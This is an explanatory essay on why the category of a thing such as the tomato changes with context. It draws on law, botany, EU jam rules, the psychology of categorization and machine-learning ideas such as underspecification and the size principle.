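# Why machines struggle to carry human concepts such as "tomato" from one context to another

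## Is a tomato a fruit or a vegetable?

A concept is whatever a person or machine has learned that lets it sort things, draw inferences about them and talk about them. A category is the set of things a concept applies to. Some categories stay much the same whoever uses them, but many change with context, meaning the setting and the user's purpose. The standard example is the tomato, which is a fruit in a botany class and a vegetable at dinner. Psychologists study how people handle such categories, and machine learning researchers study whether systems trained on text or labelled pictures can handle them too. Older systems often struggled to do so, and machines are commonly said to struggle still, but that claim has to be tested on current systems.

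### Nix v. Hedden

In the spring of 1886 the Nix family, produce merchants in New York, imported tomatoes from the West Indies. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a 10 per cent duty on vegetables "in their natural state, or in salt or brine", but fruits that the act did not list separately were duty-free. Edward Hedden, the collector of the port, charged the duty. The Nixes paid under protest and sued to get their money back. The case, *Nix v. Hedden*, reached the United States Supreme Court, which issued its opinion in May 1893 (reproduced on FindLaw).

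The evidence at the trial consisted almost entirely of dictionary entries. Counsel for the importers read the definitions of "fruit" and "vegetables" from Webster's, Worcester's and the Imperial, then asked two men with thirty years in the produce business whether the trade used the words in any special way. Both said, more or less, that it did not, though one added that traders used "fruit" only for plants or parts of plants that contain the seeds, which should have helped the importers. Counsel then read the entries for "tomato". Hedden's lawyer responded by reading Webster's entries for the pea, egg plant, cucumber, squash and pepper, presumably because all of these contain seeds and hardly anyone thinks of them as fruit. The importers' counsel then read the entries for the potato, turnip, parsnip, cauliflower, cabbage, carrot and bean. Neither side offered more evidence, and the judge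 directed a verdict for Hedden.

The Supreme Court upheld it. Justice Horace Gray conceded that tomatoes are botanically "the fruit of a vine". But nobody had shown that the words had a special meaning in the trade, so the words in the tariff had to take their ordinary meaning. Gray held that judges could rely on their own knowledge of English for that, using dictionaries only as an aid to memory. In ordinary speech, he reasoned, tomatoes are vegetables, because people grow them in kitchen gardens and because they are "usually served at dinner in, with, or after the soup, fish, or meats" and "not, like fruits generally, as dessert". He also cited an earlier case in which the court had refused to class beans as seeds because people eat them as a vegetable, even though they are seeds in botany.

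Gray did not base his account of ordinary speech on any survey of how people spoke. Gales, Solan and Tobia (2025), in a book chapter on corpus linguistics (the study of language through large collections of text), have since examined nineteenth-century trade sources and found the tomato described as a vegetable, as a fruit, and sometimes as both at once. This evidence might not have changed the result. The court was willing to follow a trade meaning if one existed, but a trade that classed tomatoes both ways had no settled meaning, so the court may still have been right to fall back on ordinary speech. The evidence does, however, seem to weaken Gray's claim that sellers and consumers alike called tomatoes vegetables.

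### The botanist's fruit and the jam-maker's

Botanists define a fruit by the part of the plant it develops from. The botanist Lawrence Kelly (2014), in *What Is A Fruit?*, defines it as a mature, ripened ovary together with its contents. The ovary is the part of the flower that encloses the ovules, which become seeds after fertilisation. The ripe fruit then spreads the seeds or attracts animals that will.

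The definition is exact, but some of its results are surprising. Tomatoes, aubergines, green beans and okra are all fruits, as are acorns, walnuts in their shells, and grains of wheat and rice. A strawberry's true fruits are the small dry specks on its surface, each containing a single seed, because the red flesh is not ovary tissue.

Botanists have a large vocabulary for kinds of fruit (a tomato is a berry, and so is an avocado), but Kelly notes that they have no strict definition of "vegetable". The foods people call vegetables come from many parts of the plant. Celery is a leaf stalk, lettuce a leaf, asparagus a stem, the potato a tuber, the carrot a root, and broccoli a cluster of flower buds. People group them together because of how cooks use them.

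Botany has a category for fruits but none for vegetables, so classifying a tomato as a botanical fruit leaves open whether it is also a vegetable. Iowa State Extension's *Is a tomato a fruit or a vegetable?*, a page of advice for gardeners, answers "both". In common usage, a vegetable is a plant part that people eat with the main course, which can be a botanical fruit. The two words exclude each other only in cooking, where "fruit" means roughly what people eat for dessert.

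European Union law on jam uses yet another definition of fruit. *Council Directive 2001/113/EC* (2001) defines jam as a gelled mixture of sugars, water and the pulp or purée of one or more kinds of fruit, and producers may use the name only for products that meet this definition. An annex counts tomatoes as fruit "for the purposes of this Directive", along with carrots, sweet potatoes, the edible parts of rhubarb stalks, cucumbers, pumpkins, melons and water-melons. It also lists ginger root under the fruit heading.

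That list follows neither botanical nor culinary usage. Tomatoes, cucumbers and pumpkins are botanically fruits but are treated as vegetables in most kitchens, while carrots and sweet potatoes are not fruits in either sense. All of them can be made into jam, for which the law sets a minimum fruit content. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1438* (2024), whose rules have applied since 14 June 2026, raised that minimum from 350 to 450 grams of fruit per kilogram of jam as a general rule. It did not change the list of fruits, and neither did the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/1438* (2026), which corrects a passage about honey. As of December 2026, carrots still count as fruit under the European Union's jam rules.

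None of these answers is wrong about tomatoes. A botanist studying how plants reproduce has good reason to group the tomato with the acorn. A customs officer reading a statute about provisions needs the word as people who buy and sell food would understand it. The jam directive is meant to keep labels accurate, and if it didn't count carrots as fruit, carrot jam could not legally be called jam.

### Disguised queries

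Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, gave a general account of such disputes in *Disguised Queries* (2008), an essay in his series "A Human's Guide to Words". In the essay's story, a new factory worker has to sort objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. "Bleggs" are blue, egg-shaped, furry, flexible and opaque, while "rubes" are red, cube-shaped, smooth, hard and translucent. The factory separates them because bleggs generally contain vanadium ore and rubes contain palladium.

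The word "generally" causes trouble because only about 98 per cent of ordinary-looking bleggs contain vanadium, while the other 2 per cent contain palladium. Suppose the worker picks up an object that looks like a blegg in every way, and the scanner finds palladium inside. Is it a blegg? It has to go in the rube bin, since the objects are sorted for their metal. But nearly all bleggs also glow faintly in the dark, and those with palladium glow about as often as the rest. Anyone predicting whether this object will glow should therefore treat it as a blegg.

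So the worker knows everything that matters about the object and can still feel that a question remains. Yudkowsky argues that "Is this object a blegg?" "may stand in for different queries on different occasions", such as which bin the object belongs in, which metal it contains, or whether it glows. Once the worker has those answers, there is nothing more to find out. The blegg question is a disguised query, meaning that someone asks whether an object belongs to a category in order to learn something else.

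The question of whether a tomato is a fruit also divides into several narrower questions. A tomato grows from the ovary of a flower and holds seeds. An importer in 1886 owed ten per cent duty on it, and it counts towards the fruit in a jar of European jam. A guest would probably not be glad to find it in a fruit salad. The same is true of a carrot, except that it doesn't grow from the ovary of a flower or hold seeds. Someone who knows all this doesn't need a further ruling on whether the tomato is *really* a fruit.

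The account fits the factory case better than the customs case. In the factory, the metal is inside the object whatever anyone calls it, so the worker can ignore the word and look for the metal. In law, however, the category sometimes creates the fact that the questioner wants to establish. Whether the importer owed the duty depended on whether the tomato was a vegetable within the meaning of the act, and no inspection of the tomato could settle that. Gray had to find out what the word meant to the people the statute addressed, and anyone who now classifies goods for customs, by hand or with software, is in much the same position.

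The meaning of an everyday word comes from how people use it, and a definition is a later attempt to describe that use. A short post by the LessWrong user hangedman, *Are tomatoes fruits or vegetables?*, takes up Yudkowsky's essays on words through two characters, Lemon and Bean. Lemon insists that a tomato is by definition a fruit because it is the part of the plant that contains the seeds. Bean has never thought of tomatoes as fruits and, searching for a reason, suggests that fruits are sweet. The post argues that Bean came up with this reason only when Lemon asked for a definition, and that she had learned both words from years of cooking, eating and talking to other people. People used "fruit" and "vegetable" for centuries before the first English dictionary appeared in 1604, so Lemon's definition has no special authority over Bean's experience.

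This is a persuasive account of how people acquire ordinary words, and it fits the way Gray treated the dictionaries. It also fits the finding that people consider some fruits better examples than others, which psychologists have measured for many foods, including the tomato. The post's remedy is less convincing. It proposes to call all edible plant matter "vegetable" and make fruit a subclass, so that tomatoes and wheat each count as both. One reader objected that a person who promises vegetables and serves cream of wheat has misled the guests. The objection is a good one because hardly anyone talks the way the post proposes, and ordinary usage is the post's own standard.

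Botanists and legislators, by contrast, define a word first and then use it accordingly. The European Union's legislators could classify carrots as fruit in the jam directive without first observing jam-makers call them that. Usage can still lead legislators to change a definition later. The older jam rules reserved "marmalade" for a citrus product, although shoppers in several of the Union's languages use "marmalade" and "jam" interchangeably. Since June 2026, member states may let producers sell other jams as marmalade, and the citrus product has become "citrus marmalade".

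### What a machine would have to learn

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, called training data, how to label new ones. Suppose one team trains a classifier on supermarket photographs in which tomatoes are labelled "vegetable", and another team trains one on botanical plates in which they are labelled "fruit". Each program may do its own job without error, but neither can tell when the other label is needed, because a picture of a tomato does not show what the person asking wants to know.

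Many systems represent each word or image as an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, so that one can measure how close two things are. If a system keeps fixed embeddings, the distances from "tomato" to "apple" and to "carrot" stay the same whatever the purpose. Language models, which chatbots are built on, are more flexible. A language model is a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) trained to predict text. It computes a new embedding each time a word occurs, based partly on the surrounding text, so "tomato" can have different embeddings in a recipe and in a botany lecture. A vision-language model, trained on images and text together, can take the tomato from a photograph and the purpose from a written request.

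"Concept transfer" in machines can mean that a system correctly applies a concept it learned in one context to another. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, gives the example of a system that can tell whether a picture contains a hot dog and is then shown a sausage in an unfamiliar kind of bread. The term can also mean transfer from people to machines, which aims to give a system the groupings that people already use. Google DeepMind (2025) did this with a vision model whose internal map of objects had no visible order. Researchers rearranged the map using human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out, and afterwards food, animals and furniture lay in separate regions.

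Learning what people know about a concept does not guarantee that a model will apply it correctly in context. A model may learn from human writing everything people know about tomatoes and still classify a tomato as a fruit, as a botanist would, when the question is about cooking, where it counts as a vegetable.

Current chatbots do well when the question is asked without a stated purpose. The AI company Opper has published answers from several that had to vote for "fruit" or "vegetable" under that condition. One described the culinary use, cited *Nix v. Hedden*, correctly explained that the ruling concerned trade law, and then voted "fruit" because, it said, science takes precedence when the question is what something fundamentally is. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also voted "fruit", on botanical grounds. Yudkowsky would presumably object to "fundamentally", but it is hard to call either vote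 an error when only one word was allowed and many people would have answered the same way.

Asking a system to explain both senses of "tomato" is therefore too easy a test. A harder test gives it a task that requires the cook's sense without mentioning the distinction, such as writing a shopping list in the order of the shop's aisles or suggesting a fruit salad from a photograph of the kitchen counter. Researchers can observe what models do by default. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that two vision-language models, when not prompted for expert answers, tended to describe pictures at the intermediate level of generality that people favour, using "bird" rather than "animal" or "sparrow". The models picked up this human habit without instruction, but a single good default is not enough for "tomato", because the right sense changes with the task.

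## How do people sort things into categories, and how much does context change the result?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people sort things, often using fruits and vegetables, and have found that people are less flexible than the tomato example suggests. In that example, people supposedly switch without effort between the botanist's sense of "tomato" and the cook's, so a machine that calls a tomato a fruit whatever the task looks rigid by comparison.

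### Why definitions lost ground

In the oldest theory, a concept is a definition, that is, a list of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. The theory suited early experiments because the experimenters had defined the categories themselves. In work that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956, people looked at cards that varied in shape, colour, number and border. They picked cards to test and used the experimenter's answers to work out a rule such as "white and square".

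Most everyday categories don't seem to have a definition that includes every member and excludes everything else. *Categorization and Concepts*, a review chapter by Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, goes through the standard objections to such definitions. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no definition of "game" includes frisbee, baseball and roulette while excluding wars, debates and leisurely walks. Even "unmarried man" doesn't quite define "bachelor". The Pope and an 80-year-old widower with four children are both unmarried men, but calling either a bachelor sounds wrong. One can add a condition to exclude each awkward case, but there always seems to be another. A definition also doesn't explain why people reliably rate robins and eagles differently as examples of birds, since both meet it equally.

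The results in *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) are the hardest to reconcile with the theory. Thirty Princeton students judged 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", saying whether the first belonged to the category named by the second, and repeated the task some weeks later. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about whether bookends are furniture, and they often changed their own answers on borderline items like this.

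When people changed their answers about what belongs in a category, the changes were concentrated among items that a separate group of students had rated as middling examples. Differing definitions could explain why people disagree with each other, but they make it harder to explain why one person would change their mind about bookends without learning anything new about them. If people had sharp definitions but applied them carelessly, we would expect careless answers about chairs as well.

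### Family resemblance

Wittgenstein proposed instead that the members of a category are related like those of a family. If letters stand for features, a category might contain things with the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Each shares a feature with at least one other, but no feature is common to all four.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, found a way to measure this. They took six categories, including fruit and vegetable, and chose twenty members of each, from very good examples to poor ones. Then they asked 400 psychology students to list the properties of these items, with a minute and a half for each. Two judges removed properties that were plainly false and credited a property to any other item that obviously had it. The score for an item was

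family resemblance = the sum, over all its properties, of the number of items in the category that have that property.

A property shared by fifteen of the twenty fruits therefore added 15 to the score of each of those fifteen, while a property unique to the coconut added 1 to its score.

Rosch had already collected typicality ratings, in which other people judged how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The two rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.85 for fruit, 0.84 for vegetables, and higher for the other four categories (1 would mean identical rankings). Rosch and Mervis also tried a scoring rule that gave less extra credit to very common properties, and it made hardly any difference.

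Orange, apple and banana head the fruit list. Tomato is nineteenth and olive twentieth, just below coconut. Among the vegetables, where peas and carrots lead, tomato is twelfth, ahead of onion and potato. So the tomato was a poor fruit and a middling vegetable, at least for American raters of the 1970s. (These are ranks among twenty selected items. People had rated fifty or sixty in each category, so the tomato wasn't necessarily the second-worst fruit of all.)

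The only property that all twenty fruits shared was that people eat them, which is also true of bread. But the five most typical fruits had sixteen properties in common, while the five least typical had none. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a definition must exist, even when they can't produce one, because the word "fruit" makes them think of oranges and apples, which do have a lot in common.

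Typical members also tend to belong less strongly to other categories. When another 400 students listed three categories for each item, the better examples of fruit were generally those for which "fruit" most clearly outranked the other categories. The tomato is presumably a less typical fruit because "vegetable" is a strong alternative.

All this evidence is correlational, because researchers can't alter a real category such as "fruit" to test what happens. Rosch and Mervis therefore also invented categories of letter strings, in which they controlled how much the strings overlapped. People learned the strings with more overlap more easily and rated them as better examples.

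The summary of a category's most common properties is usually called its prototype. Prototype theory says that people classify a thing by how closely it resembles this summary. Rosch did not go that far. She wrote that her principles were not a model of how adults' minds process categories, and in *Principles of Categorization* she listed the effect of context on prototypes among the problems her account had not solved.

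### A cut-off on similarity

Typicality comes in degrees, but many questions about categories need a yes or no answer. A penguin is a much less typical bird than a robin, but almost everyone agrees that both are birds. Some theorists concluded that judgments of typicality and category membership must come from different mental processes.

The psychologist James Hampton thinks one process is enough. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) defends his threshold model at length. In this model, a person judges how similar a thing is to the prototype and says yes if the similarity passes a cut-off. Robins and penguins both pass, but robins pass by a wider margin, which shows up only in typicality ratings. The similarity a person calls to mind and the cut-off both vary a little from one occasion to the next. A bookend lies close to the cut-off, so the same person can say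 yes one month and no the next. This would explain the changed answers that McCloskey and Glucksberg observed.

If the variation follows a normal distribution, the probability of a yes depends on typicality as

P(yes) = Φ(a + b × typicality),

where Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a normal distribution lying below a given point. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, fitted this curve to McCloskey and Glucksberg's data on 482 items and found a = −2.91 and b = 0.57, with typicality on a ten-point scale adjusted for differences between the categories. An item rated 3 should then get a yes from about 12 per cent of people, an item rated 5 from 48 per cent, and an item rated 8 from 95 per cent. The predictions correlated with the real answers at 0.93. That figure flatters the model somewhat, because the list included pairs like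 "car" and "animal", which any theory would get right. For the 324 items on which people were really divided, the correlation was 0.85, which is still high.

The tomato and the olive were among 36 items that lay well off the curve. People accepted both as fruits more often than their typicality predicted. The reverse was true of whales and seals, which people rated as fairly fish-like but seldom accepted as fish. Hampton then asked twenty students which items belonged to their categories "only technically speaking". People had tended to accept these items more often than their typicality predicted. People seem to have heard that botanists call the tomato a fruit, and to give this more weight when deciding whether it is one than when judging how good an example it is.

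This could mean that a botanical rule overrides similarity, or that people still go by similarity but weight the properties differently for the two questions. Hampton leans towards similarity, but acknowledges the psychologist Lance Rips's objection that a theory whose weights can change from task to task can fit almost any result. People's technical knowledge is often limited. Some students marked sharks and seahorses as only technically fish, while others marked them as technically *not* fish. They may have suspected that experts had an answer, without knowing it themselves.

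The tomato is also a borderline vegetable. *5.2 Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, describes another of Hampton's experiments, in which people only just accepted seaweed as a vegetable and only just rejected tomatoes.

### Stored examples and causal theories

People might also classify by similarity without having a prototype. According to exemplar theories, they remember particular cases and compare new things with those. In a 1968 experiment, Michael Posner and Steven Keele showed people dot patterns made by slightly shifting the dots of a hidden original. People later sorted the original, which they had never seen, more accurately than they sorted new distortions of it. Goldstone and colleagues explain that a memory containing only examples could produce this result as well as a prototype could, because the original resembles all the remembered distortions at once. Exemplar theories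 also predict that people will do better on patterns they have seen than on new ones equally far from the original. They do, and a prototype alone doesn't explain why. The problem with exemplar theories is that it is implausible that anyone keeps a separate record of every apple.

Other psychologists think both accounts leave out what people know about causes. If a man jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed, onlookers may well classify him as drunk. Few people would list jumping into pools fully dressed as a typical property of drunk people, but drunkenness would explain it. In an experiment by Susan Carey, children said that a toy monkey was more like a human than a worm was, but after learning that humans have spleens, they were more likely to say that the worm had one than that the toy monkey did. Rips told adults about a bird that toxic waste had changed into something like an insect.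 They judged that it was more similar to an insect but was still a bird.

Results like these are a problem for any theory in which similarity alone decides category membership. But people don't apply their causal theories very consistently. In an earlier experiment, Hampton told people about a fruit that grew on an orange tree but, because of special growing conditions, looked and tasted like a lemon. Only a third said that it was really an orange. Similarly, only a third said that a creature with zebra parents was really a zebra after an experimental diet had made it look and behave like a horse. Some may have believed that a diet can change an animal's species, but appearance and behaviour evidently strongly influenced people's judgements.

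The argument between these accounts has mostly ended in compromise. According to Shea's encyclopedia entry *Concepts* (2024), researchers gradually accepted that prototypes, examples and causal theories all play a part, and that people use different information about the same thing on different occasions. Someone hunting birds thinks of different facts about them than someone choosing one as a pet. Goldstone and colleagues caution that researchers tend to find whatever their materials favour. Categories built from rules produce evidence for rules, and categories made by distorting a single pattern produce evidence for prototypes.

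### Foods that belong to several categories

People can put one thing in several categories that divide the world differently. Psychologists call this cross-classification, and it is common with foods. In *Food for thought*, Ross and Murphy (1999) ran seven studies and found that people group foods both by kind, such as vegetables or meats, and by the occasion for eating them, such as breakfast foods or snacks. People sorted foods into piles mainly by kind, though the occasion had some influence. Categories like "breakfast food" came to mind less readily than kinds did, but more readily than categories made up for the experiment. People could draw inferences from both groupings, and each was better for some inferences than for others.

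But people who know two categories for a thing don't necessarily use both. Murphy and Ross (1999), in *Induction with cross-classified categories*, told people invented facts about two categories to which a food belonged. For example, people learned that a certain mould spoils 75 per cent of breads, along with a corresponding fact about breakfast foods, and then estimated how likely the mould was to spoil a bagel, which is both. They combined the two categories no more than people do when they are unsure what a thing is, and in that situation people mostly reason from the likeliest category and ignore the rest. They made much more use of both categories only when the procedure drew their attention to the relevant feature in each.

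This flexibility is limited. People seem mostly to pick one category and reason from it, so picking the right one matters a good deal. A cook who thinks of the tomato as a vegetable will probably do fine without considering its seeds.

### What a change of setting does

Context affects which members of a category people find typical. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) review the main demonstrations in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*. In 1983, Roth and Shoben found that after sentences such as "The bird crossed the farmyard", people read "chicken" faster than "robin", although they usually read the name of the more typical bird faster. Barsalou and Sewell asked people to judge foods or vehicles from different points of view, such as that of a suburban housewife or a farmer, and rankings from very different points of view had little in common. Douglas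 Medin and colleagues asked taxonomists, landscape gardeners and park maintenance workers to sort trees by similarity, and each profession relied on some differences that the others ignored.

These effects are large, but none of them changes what belongs to the category. A robin is still a bird in a farmyard, even though people don't expect to see one there. The tree experts were different people with different jobs, so their results show what years of practice can do, rather than what happens when one person switches between tasks in an afternoon.

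In an unpublished study of eggs, Braisby and Franks came closer to changing what people count as a member of a category. They compared things that look like eggs but aren't made of egg, such as a chocolate Easter egg, with things made of egg that don't look like eggs, such as scrambled egg. People who took a sculptor's perspective gave more weight to appearance than those who took a biologist's. So did people who imagined talking to a four-year-old, compared with those who imagined talking to an adult learning English. (William Labov's well-known experiments on what people call a cup are related.) Hampton and colleagues suspect that the egg results mainly reflect how people use words, because participants had to say whether "egg" was an appropriate word for each object. Someone can call a chocolate egg an egg without believing that it is one.

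### What a stated purpose does

Braisby and Franks had also argued that categories seem vague largely because experimenters leave out the context. If nobody says why it matters whether a television is furniture, each person assumes a purpose, and different purposes lead to different answers. Yudkowsky's account of disguised queries implies much the same. If this is right, people who know the purpose should agree more with each other and change their own answers less.

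Hampton and colleagues tested this on students at the University of Chicago, using eight categories of 24 items each. The fruit list included the tomato, olive, cucumber, rhubarb, carrot and ginger, which a botanist, a cook and a European jam-maker might class differently. One group of twenty students got no context. A second group got a practical purpose, such as arranging a mail-order catalogue so that customers would find things where they expected them. A third got a technical purpose. For vegetables, they imagined advising a government body on rules for growers and decided which produce the chapter on vegetables should cover, a task similar to that of the judges in *Nix v. Hedden*. Everyone repeated the task three or four weeks later, and forty other students rated typicality.

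The purposes made almost no difference to how much people disagreed. The table gives the percentage of answers that went against the majority.

| Category | No context | Practical purpose | Technical purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Vegetable | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| Furniture | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Tool | 24 | 17 | 20 |
| Sport | 23 | 19 | 24 |
| All eight categories | 18.6 | 17.1 | 18.0 |

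Chance could easily produce overall differences this small. The experiment would very probably have detected a drop of five percentage points, though it could have missed a smaller one. Context didn't make people more consistent either. They repeated their earlier answer 90 per cent of the time without a context, and 91 and 89 per cent with the two contexts. The technical purpose didn't make people stricter or less reliant on typicality, although Hampton and colleagues had expected it to do both.

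The clearest exception was a story about a department store that needed a database of its stock. Students who read it seem to have pictured the store's layout, and they were less willing to count electrical appliances as furniture, presumably because stores sell them in another department. For tools, the same story reduced disagreement, made answers more consistent and narrowed the category. Sports showed a smaller shift. Typicality predicted the answers well when the purpose was a library index, but people gave more weight to skill when the purpose was technical or no purpose was given, which favoured darts and billiards over jogging and aerobics. Fruits and vegetables showed no comparable change.

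The students may have skimmed the stories, so in a second experiment Hampton and colleagues had forty new students explain the situation aloud and spend a minute discussing how they would decide. The recordings show that they understood the task and that many intended to go by gut feeling. Disagreement was 21 per cent under the technical purpose and 17 per cent under the practical one, so careful attention to the rules did not increase agreement. A third experiment let people answer in degrees, from "not at all" to "completely". Students with a technical purpose gave clear-cut answers slightly less often (81 per cent of the time, against 85), even though a regulation might be expected to call for them. The difference is too small to mean much.

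These results are strong evidence against the idea that vagueness is just missing context. They are weaker evidence that purpose doesn't matter, because the stories were written to avoid favouring any particular members or properties. For example, helping to draft a fair regulation for vegetable growers gives an adviser no reason to count the tomato as a vegetable or to exclude it. Hampton and colleagues expect that a different story would have had a large effect. They give the example of a foundation that funds sport to improve public health, which would presumably include disco dancing and exclude chess. The cook's question is similar, because someone choosing ingredients for a fruit salad has a reason to care about how sweet a tomato is, but not about whether it develops from a flower's ovary.

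Human categories are flexible, but less so than the tomato story suggests. People have a fairly stable default sense of what counts as a fruit, and hearing what a classification is for hardly changes it. They adjust when the situation makes particular properties matter, or when it reminds them of an arrangement they already know, as the department store did. A chatbot that answers "fruit" unless given a reason to answer differently is not obviously more rigid than Chicago undergraduates are.

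People's answers are also a noisy standard for judging a program. For items in the middle of the typicality scale, about a third of the answers in the first Chicago experiment went against the majority, and people changed nearly a fifth of their own answers within a month. A program that disagreed with the majority on one in three of those items would do about as well as the average student. That much disagreement would count against the program only on a task where people agree, such as the fruit salad task.

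## Why do examples of a category not settle where it ends?

Someone teaching a program what fruit is will probably begin with clear cases, because people agree on them. Suppose the training data consist of apple, peach and grape, labeled "fruit", and carrot, potato and lettuce, labeled "vegetable". At least two rules fit all six labels. A fruit could be the part of a plant that contains the seeds, or it could be a plant food that people serve as dessert. The two rules give different labels to some foods outside the training data.

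| Food | Seed rule | Dessert rule |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, peach, grape | fruit | fruit |
| Carrot, potato, lettuce | vegetable | vegetable |
| Tomato, cucumber | fruit | vegetable |
| Rhubarb | vegetable | fruit |

The seed rule and the dessert rule both have zero training error, which gives no reason to choose between them. Adding clear cases such as plums and cabbages wouldn't help, because they fit both rules too. Typical examples may even be the least useful for finding where a category ends. Rosch and Mervis found that typical fruits have a lot in common, and any shared property that vegetables lack could be the rule. A labelled tomato would separate the two rules, but a botanist and a cook would label it differently.

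Many more than two rules also fit the six training labels. Tomato, cucumber and rhubarb can each be a fruit or a vegetable, which makes eight combinations, all consistent with those labels. The tomato is a fruit in four of them and a vegetable in the other four. If someone labels the cucumber, four combinations remain, and the tomato is a fruit in two of them. A learner that treats all the combinations alike therefore learns nothing about a food until someone labels that food. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem is that, without prior knowledge, all statistical learners generalise equally well when averaged over every possible distribution of data (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024, *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*).

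So a learner has to favour some rules before it sees the data. Researchers call this an inductive bias, and people have many. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (Tenenbaum and McCoy, 2026) uses a well-known example in which someone points to a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could mean the rabbit, its ear or its whisker, but people tend to assume that a new word names a whole object.

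### The ugly duckling theorem

A learner that groups the tomato with whichever training examples it resembles most still relies on a bias, because similarity depends on one. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969.

Suppose any grouping of things counts as a category, and we measure how similar two things are by counting the categories they share. An apple, a tomato and a carrot can form eight groupings: the empty one, three with one member, three with two, and one with all three. The apple and the tomato share two of these, {apple, tomato} and {apple, tomato, carrot}. Every other pair also shares exactly two, so the tomato is no more like the apple than it is like the carrot. With n objects there are 2ⁿ groupings, and any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of them. This is called the ugly duckling theorem, because by this measure a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each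 other.

We could sensibly leave out a property like "apple or carrot, but not tomato", or give it very little weight, because it hardly seems like a real property and nobody counts this way. But doing so is a bias, and the theorem only shows that some bias of this kind is necessary. Allowing only simple properties doesn't remove the bias, because which ones are simple depends on the vocabulary we start with.

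The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a similar conclusion in a 1972 essay. Two things are similar in some respect or other, and which respects matter depends on context and interest. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin later illustrated the problem with plums and lawnmowers. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms and less than 10,001 kilograms, neither can hear well, and both can be dropped. They have endless properties in common and endless differences. A tomato is like an apple if having seeds counts for a lot, and like a carrot if going well with salt counts for more. A program that compares embeddings also has such weights, set by its training whether or not anyone chose them for the task.

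### Equal test scores

Engineers usually choose between trained models by testing them on examples that they held back from the training data. But these come from the same source as the training examples, so they may not separate the rival rules either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-back data. Which one it actually produces can then depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers it starts from. (Some of the rules that tie may be shortcuts, which work only because of some peculiarity of the training data.)

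Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Data from the first weeks determine only this difference, not β or D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 a day and D is ten days, and also if β is 0.7 and D is two days, so the early curves look the same. But in the standard equations, about 30 per cent of the population are infected at the peak of the ten-day disease, and less than 5 per cent at the peak of the two-day one.

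D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. All got about 75.9 per cent of the test photographs right, but pairs of copies disagreed on an average of 16 per cent of those photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in more varied positions and settings, pairs disagreed 51 per cent of the time.

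That last figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. The networks were right about only 26 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs, so they could often disagree by making different mistakes, and their overall accuracy on ObjectNet hardly varied. The results on heavily pixelated photographs are stronger evidence. The copies' accuracy on these had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

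These networks are now old, and even in 2020 a larger one that had first trained on 300 million other images did better. Its copies disagreed on 6 per cent of ImageNet photographs and 25 per cent of ObjectNet ones. More varied training data rule out more of the rival rules, but they can't rule out a rule that fits all of the data. For "fruit", the seed rule and the dessert rule are each correct in some contexts.

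### The size principle

People often learn a word from a few examples of what it applies to, without being told what it doesn't apply to. In experiments by the psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum, people saw one or more toys, learned that these were "Feps", and then picked out other Feps. If all the examples are Dalmatians, people tend to take the word to mean Dalmatians, although the meanings "dog" and "animal" would fit the examples just as well.

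In 2013 Jia, Abbott and colleagues, in *Visual Concept Learning*, set out the usual mathematical account of this. The learner has a set of hypotheses about what the word means. Each hypothesis h has a prior probability P(h), which is how plausible it was before any examples. After seeing the examples, the learner updates by Bayes' rule:

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × P(examples | h).

If someone draws n examples at random from everything the word applies to, then

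P(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ,

where |h| is the number of things in the category. The probability is zero if any example lies outside it. This is the size principle. Small categories gain on large ones with every example that fits both, because it would be an odd coincidence to draw three Dalmatians in a row from all the dogs in the world.

Suppose a learner sees a tomato, then a cucumber, then a bell pepper, and has three equally plausible hypotheses about which category they belong to. The sizes below are invented round numbers.

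| Hypothesis | Size | After tomato | After cucumber | After bell pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad vegetables | 10 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.992 |
| Botanical fruits | 50 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Edible plants | 200 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

For the tomato, the three likelihoods are 1/10, 1/50 and 1/200. They add up to 0.125, and the smallest category's 0.1 is 80 per cent of that. After three examples each likelihood is cubed, and the two larger categories together make up less than 1 per cent of the total.

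To decide whether a new food belongs to the category, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it. An apple is a botanical fruit and an edible plant but not a salad vegetable, so its chance of belonging is 20 per cent after the tomato and less than 1 per cent after the bell pepper. Lettuce rises from 84 per cent to 99 over the same examples. These changes occur even though none of the three examples was a leaf and nobody has said that apples don't count.

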